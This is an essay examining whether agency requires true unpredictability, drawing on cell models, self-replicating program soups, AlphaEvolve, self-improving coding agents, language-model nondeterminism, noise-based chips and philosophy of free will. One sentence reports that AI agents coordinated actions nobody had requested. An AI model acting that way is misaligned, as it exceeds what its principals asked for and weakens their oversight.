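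Gillespie's algorithm can simulate a cell without listing every possible state. At each step, it calculates only the rates of the reactions that could happen next, then moves to one new state. If each of JCVI-syn3A's 493 genes could be on or off, there would be about 10<sup>148</sup> combinations, but a simulation is feasible because it visits only a tiny fraction of them. This also means that simulations can miss rare events. Fifty runs have only about a 5 per cent chance of including something that happens to one cell in a thousand.

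A cell has too many possible states for anyone to list everything it might do, but a program can still simulate examples. A shortage of measurements is a more serious obstacle, as Kolodkin and colleagues partly acknowledge. Modelling five million interactions requires at least five million rates, many of which nobody has measured in living cells. In 2008, systems biologists meeting in Tokyo set the goal of a computer replica of the human body that would be 90 per cent complete by 2038. As of 2026, the most detailed spatial model covers a bacterium with 493 genes.

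### Conditions the builders did not provide for

Real minimal cells can adapt in ways that no model of them has reproduced. In 2023 Roy Moger-Reischer, Jay Lennon and colleagues reported growing a close relative of JCVI-syn3A for 2,000 generations. Removing so many genes had cut the cell's fitness by about half, and natural selection restored the lost fitness. At six days per generation, simulating one line of descent for that long would take 33 years. Even on a much faster computer, the 2026 model could not repeat the experiment, because it has reaction rates only for existing proteins and cannot calculate a new rate when a mutation changes a protein's sequence.

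A new antibiotic would cause the same trouble, because the program includes no reaction involving the drug. Training on many conditions helps only somewhat. In *An integrative, multi-scale, genome-wide model reveals the phenotypic landscape of Escherichia coli*, Carrera, Estrela and colleagues (2014) trained a model on a large collection of measurements from genetically altered bacteria and different environments. They still call accurate prediction in new environments a challenge, even for the simplest organisms.

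Roli and colleagues' argument about fixed inventories applies well to these models, because a reaction missing from the list cannot happen in the simulated cell. But this limit depends on how the modeller describes the cell. In molecular dynamics, the modeller does not have to list in advance which molecules may stick together. A modeller could add the atoms of the new antibiotic and the forces between them, and the program would calculate where the drug binds. Standard molecular dynamics does not let molecules make or break chemical bonds, so simulating new reactions would require quantum calculations, which are even slower.

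Modellers have to choose between programs that are fast enough to complete a cell cycle and programs that could calculate a cell's response to something new. A combined program might run the fast model and switch to a slower one, or to a trained neural network, whenever an unfamiliar protein or drug appeared. The slower model or network would estimate rates for the new reactions, so biologists would not have to measure them first. None of the whole-cell models published so far extends its own list of reactions in this way, and nobody knows how accurate the estimates would have to be.

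Simpler models already do things their builders did not foresee. *A Self-Controlled and Self-Healing Model of Bacterial Cells* describes abstract simulated bacteria that assemble themselves and recover from injury, and reports that their healing was unexpectedly complex and unpredictable. These bacteria are far simpler than real ones, and their builders chose the rules of assembly, but those rules did not have to specify a separate repair for every injury.

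*The analysis of living systems can generate both knowledge and illusions* notes that every simulation omits something, but that whole-cell models can still predict behaviour. An omission shows a limit in principle only if no added detail could repair it, and nobody has identified such an omission in a cell model. The known faults of the JCVI-syn3A models may have ordinary causes, such as missing electrical charges, unmeasured rates and too little computing time for the DNA to spread out.

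## Experiments with artificial systems: novelty and noise in silicon

The builders of a cell model know what it should do because a real cell already does it. A sharper test of premise 4 is whether programs can produce things nobody had in mind, and whether they need physical noise to do so. Some programs have produced self-copying code that nobody wrote, and some have produced new mathematical methods. Pseudorandom numbers were enough for the self-copying code. But artificial systems have tended to stop producing anything new, and people still decide what counts as success in the most capable ones.

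### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of *artifacts*, such as drawings, programs or strategies for a game. The observer studies the series up to time *t* and then tries to predict the artifact at a later time *T*. The size of the error is the loss, ℓ(*t*,*T*), and E stands for its average over any chance in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

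- *Novelty*: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*,*T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*,*T*)]. However much the observer has studied, something harder to predict is still to come.
- *Learnability*: for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′,*T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*,*T*)]. Studying more of the series makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

Pure noise fails this definition. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a television that shows random static. Once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, no later picture is harder to predict than the next one, so the static has no novelty. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the pictures may be novel, but they are not learnable because past channels do not help the observer predict the next. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 also fails, because the observer soon learns the rule and stops making errors.

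Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, open-ended. As it trained, it found strategies that surprised professionals. People who studied those strategies played better against it, but it kept finding new ones that beat them. Another DeepMind system, AdA, learned to solve unfamiliar tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of tasks and the size of its neural network. They therefore call AdA open-ended with a time horizon of about a month. Experiments can establish open-endedness only over a finite period, because nobody can observe a system forever.

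This property differs from biological agency because its definition includes neither goals nor a system's need to keep itself going. AlphaGo plays to win because its designers made winning the goal. Evolution meets the definition, though few biologists would call it an agent. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an agent on most accounts, but it doesn't meet the definition because an observer could soon learn everything it does. The definition also allows systems whose possibilities can be listed in advance, such as AlphaGo, which always chooses from a list of legal moves.

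### Self-copying programs from a random soup

AlphaGo began with a goal, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, wanted to see what programs would do without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a very simple language called BFF. A byte has 256 possible values, and only ten of them are BFF instructions, such as moving a reading head one place to the right or copying a byte from the reading head to the writing head. In each round, or epoch, the computer does the following:

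1. It pairs the programs at random and joins each pair into one tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs each tape as a single program for at most 8,192 steps. Instructions and data share the tape, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner.
3. It cuts each tape in half and returns both halves to the soup.
4. It changes 0.024 per cent of the bytes at random.

These rules do not reward copying, yet in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected the takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress far more than random bytes do.

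One of these replicators repeats a short loop that moves the writing head one place left, copies a byte, and moves the reading head one place right. Both heads start at the beginning of the tape, and a head that moves left from there wraps around to the end. The replicator therefore copies its first byte onto its partner's last byte, its second onto the second-to-last, and so on until it has overwritten the whole partner in reverse order. The reversed copy still works because this replicator reads the same in both directions.

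Self-replicators took over about as often when the researchers switched random mutation off. When they also replaced the random pairings with a fixed sequence, so that no new randomness entered after the start, self-replicators took over in about 50 per cent of runs. Replicators that arose by chance in the starting soup do not explain this, because only 3 of 1,000 ordinary runs had a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22 per cent of runs in which the researchers had planted a working replicator.

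The program takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator and gives identical results on a CPU and a GPU. Anyone with the code and the seed could therefore rerun the soup and see the same first replicator appear in the same place.

The 2024 paper concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, and not from random change. Members of the same Google team have since qualified this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, wrote a program that checks directly whether a tape copies itself. They used it to count how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding a replicator:

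| Source of programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program apart. With well-chosen odds, blind sampling found replicators much faster than interaction did, but a replicator found this way cannot spread because the sampled programs do not interact. Knierim and colleagues also stopped the soup from joining copied pieces into ever larger ones. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over.

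The choice of language also matters. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in nearly all runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a takeover in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. Their shortest handwritten SUBLEQ replicator was 60 bytes long, and even a variant of the language needed 25. The chance of randomly drawing one particular sequence of 25 bytes is about 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>. The team also simulated the Z80, a processor from early home computers. Several replicators that used one copying method coexisted there until others that used a faster memory instruction displaced them.

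Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors identify the replicators' takeover with the beginning of life, and he argues elsewhere that life is itself a form of computation. But the replicators do not meet the definition of biological agency. They persist by copying themselves, and nobody gave them that goal, but they depend on the computer and its owners to obtain energy and maintain the memory that holds them.

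### Why artificial evolution tended to level off

The evidence that BFF soups become more complex after a takeover is mostly anecdotal, as the 2024 paper acknowledges, and older systems give some reason for doubt. In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, in which programs compete for memory and processor time. He began with a program he had written to copy itself. Its descendants soon included parasites, short programs that reproduced by running other programs' copying code. But new kinds of organism appeared less and less often.

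Shorter programs in Tierra normally have an advantage because they are copied faster. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* (2006), by Russell Standish, reports that under full pressure for brevity, the ancestor evolved into extremely simple organisms, while without that pressure, organisms grew longer but filled up with junk. An O'Reilly essay on open-endedness claimed that no evolutionary algorithm had yet shown even a hint of nature's creativity.

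A few systems have done better by one statistical measure, developed by Mark Bedau and colleagues in the 1990s. It tracks how long each component, such as a gene, lasts in the population. To allow for luck, researchers compare the result with a "shadow" run in which selection is random. If useful components keep accumulating without levelling off, the system passes. Channon reported that his system Geb, a simulated world of creatures, was the first autonomous artificial system to pass, and then looked for weaknesses in the test. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) treats the genes of simulated organisms as the components and reports a mixed result.

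A system could pass the test by endlessly accumulating slightly different genes that all do much the same job, so a person still has to judge whether it produces new *kinds* of behaviour.

These experiments are small, which weakens the levelling off as evidence for premise 4. A BFF run of 16,000 epochs includes about a billion interactions between programs, whereas the Earth holds about 10<sup>30</sup> single-celled organisms at any moment and has done so for a very long time. But any failure could be blamed on small scale, and scale does not obviously explain Tierra's junk. Tierra's organisms had room to grow, but nothing in their world made more complex organisms more successful. A richer world might change that, but nobody has shown how rich it would have to be.

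### Programs that rewrite programs

Since 2025, researchers have had more success by letting a language model propose the variations. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The language model then rewrites existing programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best correct ones go into a database that supplies the next parents. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) stresses that the language model uses the parent programs and the human user's advice to edit code intelligently, rather than flipping characters at random.

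AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a method for multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied twice, his method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that needs only 48. This method was already implicit in the rules of algebra, as Roli and colleagues might point out, but so is every theorem that a mathematician proves. Mathematicians could also study the method and learn from it, as Hughes and colleagues' definition requires.

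People set the goal, though. They wrote the evaluator to reward fewer multiplications, and AlphaEvolve cannot choose a different goal. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) adds that AlphaEvolve has no way to steer its search other than the text in its prompt.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that rewrites part of itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. They began with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The system repeatedly picks an agent from its archive and has it study its own failures, choose an improvement and add it to its own code.

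Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks that the best agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes such as better editing tools and a step in which the agent reviewed its work. Parents are chosen from an archive of agents. Those with high scores and few offspring are most likely to be selected, but every agent keeps some chance, because a mediocre one may have excellent descendants. A version without the archive, which always built on its latest agent, did worse, as did one in which the original agent made all the changes.

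Zhang and colleagues also discarded any new agent that failed to run or could not edit code. This is the closest any of these coding systems comes to a biological goal, since a line of agents continues only if its members can keep modifying code. But the researchers imposed this rule and chose the benchmarks, and the system could not change how it selected parents.

Its successors relax some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole branches of the family tree, not only of single agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the procedure that generates new agents into the same editable program as the agent, so the system can also change how it improves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems of this kind "fully open-ended". That is premature by Hughes and colleagues' definition,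 which requires continuing novelty, because a system that can rewrite its own method of improvement might still stop producing anything new.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a 2025 experiment, let a language-model agent set its own tasks. The agent could propose and solve tasks and reuse what it had stored in earlier runs, but it tended to repeat itself and was sensitive to the wording of its prompt. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that AI agents had coordinated actions nobody had requested. The agents may have formed their own goals, or they may have been pursuing an assigned goal by means nobody had foreseen. In either case, the goals would not have to arise from a need to survive, as a bacterium's do.

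### Rounding errors in language models

Language models are also well suited to testing whether hardware noise contributes to agency. A model scores every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Programs usually use pseudorandom numbers to choose among the high-scoring tokens, but a user can set the program to always choose the top one. The same question should then produce the same answer every time, but the answers often differ.

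The variation begins with rounding. Suppose a computer that stores about 16 significant digits of each number has to add 0.1, 10<sup>20</sup> and −10<sup>20</sup>. If it adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> first, the exact total has 22 digits, so rounding removes the 0.1 and the final answer is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the answer is 0.1. Language models add up long lists of numbers, often storing far fewer digits of each, and processors can split the same list in different ways, which can change the total.

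These differences rarely matter unless two tokens have nearly equal scores. A tiny error can then change which one scores higher, and because the model works from its own earlier output, everything after that point may change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of processors could noticeably change a model's answers, especially when it writes out long chains of reasoning.

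*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* suggests that this variation could be a basis for agency. The preprint attributes the variation to the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, and argues that chaotic dynamics in the network then amplify the differences. It calls the computation "mortal", somewhat as an organism is, because nobody can repeat a given run exactly. An ordinary program can always start again from the same state, so it has nothing to lose. The preprint also argues that meaning cannot make a difference to a system whose behaviour is fixed in advance. To test its view, it proposes removing the randomness. If the system's behaviour does not change, the randomness had no constructive role.

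In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines removed the nondeterminism from a language model's output. The company's engineers found that the main cause was variation in *batch size*, the number of requests a server processes together. A busy server may split its sums differently from a quiet one, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests. The order in which parallel calculations finish was not the main cause, because the calculations that produce a model's text normally follow a fixed order for a given set of inputs.

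The engineers asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged over Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that each sum followed the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

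This counts heavily against the preprint's proposal. Nothing in the 80 answers suggests that the variation served a purpose, although the engineers did not check whether the repeatable model was less inventive, as a full version of the preprint's test would require. In another experiment, they trained a model on its own answers. The training collapsed partway through because of small numerical differences between the program that generated the answers and the program that trained the model on them. Either correcting for the differences or removing them prevented the collapse.

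The answer varies with the batch size, which other people's requests determine, so it is unpredictable only to someone who cannot see those requests. The variation is therefore not a sign that the computer has more than one possible future. Ellis's hormone is a similar case, since it affects the cell from outside the system under study.

A language model can repeat itself if it always chooses the most probable token. Deliberately varying its choices can reduce this repetition, and can also help a program such as AlphaEvolve, which needs many different proposals. But pseudorandom numbers normally supply this variation, just as a program supplied the noise in Dorval and White's neurons.

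### Chips that compute with thermal noise

Some engineers build hardware that uses the random motion of its particles. One device, the magnetic tunnel junction, has two thin magnetic layers separated by an insulator. The magnetic direction of one layer is fixed, while the other can point the same way or the opposite way, which gives a 0 or a 1. Heat flips the second layer's direction on average about once every e<sup>*E*/*kT*</sup> nanoseconds, where *E* is the energy barrier between the two directions and *kT* is the typical thermal energy of a particle.

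A barrier of 60*kT*, suitable for computer memory, gives one flip in about 3.6 billion years. Lowering it to 14*kT* gives a flip about every millisecond. The resulting device, called a *probabilistic bit* or p-bit, flips randomly between 0 and 1, and a small input current changes the odds. With input *I*, in suitable units, the chance of a 1 is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2*I*</sup>), which is 50 per cent when *I* is 0 and 88 per cent when *I* is 1.

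In 2019 William Borders and colleagues connected eight p-bits so that each influenced the odds of the others. The p-bits represented the digits of two unknown factors, and the connections made combinations with the wrong product unlikely. The network moved through many combinations but spent most of its time on the right one, which let it factor numbers as large as 945. An ordinary computer could check all 256 combinations almost instantly, so the experiment demonstrated a method rather than a new ability. In 2025 the company Extropic described a design that uses noise in ordinary transistors. It estimated that such chips could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor, but it based this figure on modelling, not on a finished full-scale chip.

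These devices refute premise 4 if it means only that computers are predictable. The Nobles would still call them tools, because engineers decide which problem the p-bits solve and how strongly the noise acts. The devices are also expected to sample more efficiently, not to do anything beyond the reach of a program with pseudorandom numbers.

Artificial selection has also used physical effects that nobody designed into a chip. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two tones apart. The final circuit worked less well when he disabled certain parts that had no wired route to the output, and when he moved it to another area of the same chip. It evidently relied on small physical properties of that piece of silicon. Chip designers therefore do not have to anticipate every physical effect that a circuit can use, but Thompson still chose the task, so the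 circuit had no goal of its own.

### True and pseudorandom sources compared

Standish made the most direct comparison of pseudorandomness and true randomness. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* argues that a pseudorandom generator limits what artificial evolution can achieve. In its account, algorithms cannot create information, so a deterministic system can never become more complex than its starting state, whereas organisms can draw on quantum randomness. To test this, Standish replaced Tierra's pseudorandom generator with a source of true randomness gathered from the computer's hardware.

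In preliminary results from 2005, he found a clear difference between Tierra's original generator and a source of true randomness. But he found little difference between true randomness and a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator, so the original generator may have been the problem. No similar comparison seems to exist for BFF, AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The limit that Standish describes is real but rarely matters. The simulator's code, the seed and a program's position in a BFF run are enough to specify that program. With 131,072 programs and 16,000 epochs, the position takes about 31 bits, so no program can be much more complex than the code and the seed together. But a BFF program has only 512 bits, fewer than the simulator's code, so the limit doesn't constrain it. This measure of complexity also gives the highest score to random junk, which contributes nothing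 to what an organism can do.

Cryptography gives another reason to expect simulated evolution to work about as well with pseudorandom numbers as with true randomness. No practical program can distinguish the output of a secure pseudorandom generator from coin flips. If true randomness gave evolution a clear advantage that a program could measure, that measurement would distinguish the two, and the generator would not be secure.

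## Philosophical arguments: whether agency needs unpredictability

Premise 3 is that open-ended agency needs unpredictability. Self-copying programs took over the BFF soup without any fresh randomness, but a defender of the premise can reply that nothing in the soup was an agent. Whether a real agent needs unpredictability depends partly on what "agent" means, so philosophers have mostly tested the premise with arguments and imagined cases. These show fairly well that a system can still be an agent if chance affects its actions, but give much less reason to think that an agent needs chance. The most serious attempt to show that freedom needs unpredictability relies on a kind of uncertainty that ordinary thermal noise does not have.

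### Two identical cockroaches

In a thought experiment, two cockroaches have lived identical lives and are in exactly the same state. The first, Live, spends Monday in a box. Thermal noise in its ion channels affects which way it runs when a shadow passes overhead, and instruments record the noise. On Tuesday the second cockroach, Tape, goes into an identical box. A device replaces the noise in Tape's channels with the recording, much as Dorval and White replaced noise in a living neuron with computer noise. The same shadows pass at the same times, and Tape does everything that Live did.

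The recording contains only the noise, which is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, not Live's movements. A channel opens when its number is below its current chance of opening. The number 0.35 leaves a channel closed when the chance is 30 per cent, but opens it if a change in voltage raises the chance to 40 per cent. Tape would therefore still respond sensibly if the experimenter moved the shadows, although it would no longer do exactly what Live did.

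The experimenter, with the recording and a good enough model of a cockroach, could predict Tape's every move on Tuesday, but nobody could have predicted Live's every move on Monday. If agency needs unpredictability, Live may be an agent but Tape is not, even though nobody watching could tell them apart.

### Eight criteria for an agent

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, try to show how a whole organism can cause its own actions without breaking any law of physics. They answer three arguments that it cannot: that its surroundings determine what it does, that some part of it does the causing, and that its smallest particles do all the causing and leave nothing for larger things to do. They argue that a system can escape all three by meeting eight criteria, each of which is a matter of degree:

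| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | a boundary, and a state out of equilibrium with the surroundings |
| Persistence | lasting long enough to have effects |
| Endogenous activity | starting some activity from within |
| Holistic integration | parts that depend on one another too closely for any one of them to determine the system's behaviour |
| Low-level indeterminacy | particles whose present state does not fix their next state |
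| Multiple realisability | responding to patterns that many different microstates can produce |
| Historicity | responses that past selection or learning has shaped |
| Agent-level normativity | things that are good or bad for the system as a whole |

A bacterium meets many of the criteria on this list. For example, its response to food depends on the state of its whole metabolism. But Potter and Mitchell do not restrict agency to living things.

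They answer the argument about particles by appealing to low-level indeterminacy. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for what particles will do next, which they think leaves some "causal slack". They call this slack "necessary but not sufficient", because many systems that have it just change at random. Organisms also have structures, built by natural selection and learning, that constrain what happens. Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, develops the idea into an account of free will in *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that physics leaves more than one future open, and that the organism as a whole, with its memories and goals, determines which one happens.

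As stated, the criterion does not separate Live from Tape. Potter and Mitchell attribute quantum indeterminacy to all matter, which includes Tape's molecules and the atoms in a laptop. To exclude Tape, the criterion would have to require indeterminacy that affects behaviour, and someone would have to explain why that kind contributes to agency.

The idea of slack does not explain it. Suppose quantum theory gives an ion channel a 30 per cent chance of opening. If the cockroach's goals raised this to 40 per cent without any physical change, quantum theory would be wrong, which Potter and Mitchell do not claim. If the cockroach's brain raises the chance by changing the voltage, that is an ordinary physical influence, and a deterministic brain could do the same.

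Potter and Mitchell have a better argument, based on multiple realisability, but it does not need indeterminacy. Suppose a neuron fires whenever at least 10 of its 20 inputs are active. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs, 616,666 make it fire. If ten inputs made it fire on some occasion, a different ten would have done so too. Whether the neuron fires therefore depends on how many inputs are active, not on which ones, so the number of active inputs can reasonably be considered the cause. The same reasoning applies to a deterministic electronic circuit that counts votes.

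Indeterminacy removes the worry that events long before the cockroach hatched had already determined which way it would run. But if chance partly determines the direction, that doesn't make it any clearer that the cockroach determines it.

### The luck objection

The luck objection is that an agent doesn't decide an outcome if chance does. Peter van Inwagen illustrated it by imagining that God replays the same events many times. Suppose God returns the world 1,000 times to the moment before Live ran, and Live runs left in 900 replays and right in the other 100. Live is the same at the start of every replay, so nothing about Live explains why it ran left on this occasion rather than right, and its run seems like the toss of a loaded coin.

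Briegel and Müller (2015) describe a dilemma for agency in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*. If the world is deterministic, the distant past and the laws of nature determine what an animal does, and the animal controls neither. If the world is indeterministic, chance seems to determine what the animal does. Briegel and Müller think the real world is indeterministic, so they concentrate on the problem of chance. They respond to it with *projective simulation*, a model that Briegel had helped develop for artificial agents.

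In this model, an agent's memory is a network of *clips*, short fragments of past experience. A sight or sound activates one clip, and the activity then jumps at random from clip to clip until it reaches one that triggers an action. If the action brings a reward, the jumps that led to it become more likely. In a simple version, two possible jumps might each start with a weight of 1, giving each a 50 per cent chance. If the first jump is then rewarded eight times, and each reward adds 1 to its weight, the weights become 9 and 1, and its chance rises to 90 per cent. The network can also create new clips by altering old ones, so before acting, the agent can imagine events that have never happened.

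If Live worked this way, its 900 runs to the left would reflect what it had learned. Briegel and Müller stress that the 90 per cent sums up many small steps through the animal's own memory, rather than a single coin toss between seeing the shadow and running. They admit that nobody can explain why one jump happened rather than another, but they deny that the jumps are accidents, because the agent's history gave each jump its odds and its role. They also argue that nobody can properly define a replay for an animal that constantly interacts with its surroundings, since a cosmic ray might hit it in one replay and not in another.

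The point about cosmic rays is weak, because a critic can count them among the chance events. The point about history is stronger. People often credit an action to someone even though chance affected the outcome. A darts player who hits the bullseye with a throw that had a one-in-ten chance of success still hit it, even if some quantum event in her arm made the difference.

But this shows only that agency can coexist with chance, whereas premise 3 is that agency requires chance. Briegel and Müller concede that an agent using pseudorandom numbers would behave similarly in most situations. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the model's flexibility seems "implausible, if not impossible" to achieve in a deterministic setting.

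Briegel and Müller also accept that an animal that simply obeyed an external coin toss could hardly be credited with the result. Tape's random numbers come from a machine, but Tape does not look up in the recording which way to run. If cockroaches work as the model says, the recorded numbers move activity from clip to clip in Tape's memory exactly as thermal noise does in Live's. By Briegel and Müller's standard, the randomness is then part of how Tape works, and Tape is not simply obeying an external coin toss.

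### Chance proposes and the agent selects

Another reply to the luck objection is that chance acts before the decision. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) describes "two-stage models", in which chance first brings options to mind and the agent then selects among them for reasons. The harnessing process that Noble and Noble describe, with its comparator, is such a model. They use it to explain how a choice can be both rational and unpredictable. The choice is rational because it fits the problem, but nobody could have known which options chance would produce.

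In this account, finding a good option depends mainly on selection. Suppose Live has ten escape routes, two of which are safe, and it can recognise a safe route when it considers one. If five routes come to mind at random, they include a safe one 78 per cent of the time, and if eight do, 98 per cent of the time. A cockroach that checked all ten in a fixed order would always find one. When there are too many options to check, random search is useful only because it produces a varied sample, which pseudorandom numbers can also do.

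Luck also remains in the first stage. If neither safe route comes to mind, Live dies because it never considered one. The Nobles also say that organisms harness stochasticity "throughout the process", which presumably includes the comparator. If chance affects which option the comparator picks, the luck objection applies to the selection too. They could reply that several options may be good enough, so it does not matter much which one the agent picks. That is reasonable, but then the agent's reasons explain why it picked a good option, and chance explains which one.

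Unpredictability is most useful against an opponent. Suppose a toad catches a cockroach only if it strikes on the side the cockroach runs to. If the cockroach runs left 70 per cent of the time, a toad that always strikes left catches it 70 per cent of the time. If the cockroach runs each way equally often and without a pattern, no strategy lets the toad catch it more than half the time. But the cockroach only needs to be unpredictable to the toad, so Tape would escape as often as Live unless the toad had the recording.

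Briegel and Müller think animals avoiding predators probably rely on real randomness because nature already supplies it. This explains well why evolution would use thermal noise, but it does not imply that a substitute for real randomness would fail.

### Dennett and List on open options

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a two-stage model in his 1978 essay *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*. Libertarians in this debate believe that people have free will and that it requires indeterminism. Dennett was a compatibilist, meaning he thought free will could exist in a deterministic world. He held that pseudorandom variation would serve someone who is deliberating as well as true chance.

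In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett compared a lottery whose organisers draw the winning number after selling all the tickets with one whose organisers draw it before selling any and keep it secret. He argued that the second lottery is just as fair, because every buyer has the same opportunity to win. If the world is deterministic, he suggested, it is as though someone drew all our lottery tickets long ago and gives us the results as we need them. Tape's recording is almost exactly like these early draws, and on Dennett's view Tape is no worse off for it. Similarly, the 1956 theorem about coin flips shows that random choices with computable odds do not let a machine compute anything new.

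Dennett also answered the objection that a deterministic agent could never have done otherwise. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he imagined two chess programs that play each other repeatedly, with pseudorandom numbers to vary the games. Suppose one program loses a game in which it could legally have castled. Rerunning the game with the same numbers would produce the same moves, so it would not show whether the program was able to castle. A programmer would learn more by changing the position or the numbers slightly. If the program castled in many of these games, it had the ability but did not use it, whereas if it never castled because nobody had programmed it to, it lacked the ability. The same test would show that Tape can run right even on an occasion when it runs left.

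Briegel and Müller object that a compatibilist account of agency is useless even if it works, because the real world is indeterministic. This does not answer Dennett's point that true chance gives a deliberator no advantage over pseudorandom numbers. That point, if correct, also holds in an indeterministic world.

According to IAI News, Noble says that rejecting genetic determinism allows "the only form of free will worth having". Dennett's earlier book *Elbow Room* is subtitled *The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting*, and his standard is useful for asking what Live has that is worth wanting and that Tape lacks. The obvious answer is an open future.

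The philosopher Christian List argues that even an agent in a deterministic world can have an open future, because its options exist at the level of beliefs, goals and actions, not at the level of particles. In a toy world, for example, the physical state is a long string of 0s and 1s, and the only law, which is deterministic, deletes the first digit at each step. The agent stays if the first digit is 0 and goes if it is 1. If the agent has stayed, gone and gone again, the original string might have begun with 0110 or 0111, so everything that has happened at the agent's level is compatible with either staying or going next.

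In the same way, Tape's memories, goals and habits on Tuesday leave open which way it will run, but its full physical state, including the recording, does not. A critic may object that this openness is just ignorance of the physical details. List replies that beliefs and goals are indispensable for explaining what people do, so scientists should treat them as real, along with the options that exist at the psychological level. This is plausible, but even a tossed coin has two possible results if a description leaves out how it spins. In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), List therefore also requires a free agent to have goals and intentions that cause its actions, which a coin does not have.

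If List is right, Potter and Mitchell could drop low-level indeterminacy from their criteria and keep their account of how larger patterns cause behaviour.

### MacKay's argument about prediction

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that a choice can be open to the person making it even if her brain is as mechanical as clockwork. He assumed that a change in what a person believes involves a change in her brain. Suppose a scientist examines Anna's brain and calculates that she will order tea. If Anna hears the prediction and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist used for the calculation, so the prediction may fail.

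The scientist could try to allow for this by looking for a prediction that will come true if Anna believes it. But that calculation is for a brain that believes the prediction, so it does not apply to Anna if she does not believe it, and she makes no mistake in rejecting it. MacKay concluded that no prediction exists that Anna would be right to accept and wrong to reject. He wrote that for the person who has to choose, choosing is "not something to be observed or predicted, but to be done".

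MacKay's argument works better for predictions of a brain's exact state than for predictions of what a person does. If Anna will order tea no matter what anyone tells her, the prediction that she will order tea is correct whether or not she believes it. MacKay was writing about normal choices, in which what people believe can affect what they do, but many ordinary choices are as predictable as Anna's.

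Noble and Noble amended MacKay's argument by adding that chance could make a rerun of MacKay's brain film end differently. They add that a challenge can have many rational solutions, so either ending could be a free choice. This amendment separates Live from Tape, because a replay of Monday might go differently for Live, while a replay of Tuesday with the same recording would go the same way for Tape. MacKay's original argument does not separate them, because if the two were people, no prediction would bind either of them. It also does not separate people from computers, since a contrarian program can defy predictions too.

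In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) finds little comfort in MacKay's argument. A predictor could write down what Anna will do, seal the prediction in an envelope, and let her open it after she acts. If the predictions were always right, he suggests, her view of herself would probably change as much as if she had known them in advance. He also doubts that the calculation would be too difficult, because the predictor would need only slightly more computing power than Anna's brain uses, provided it could get the necessary information about her.

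### Aaronson on copying and prediction

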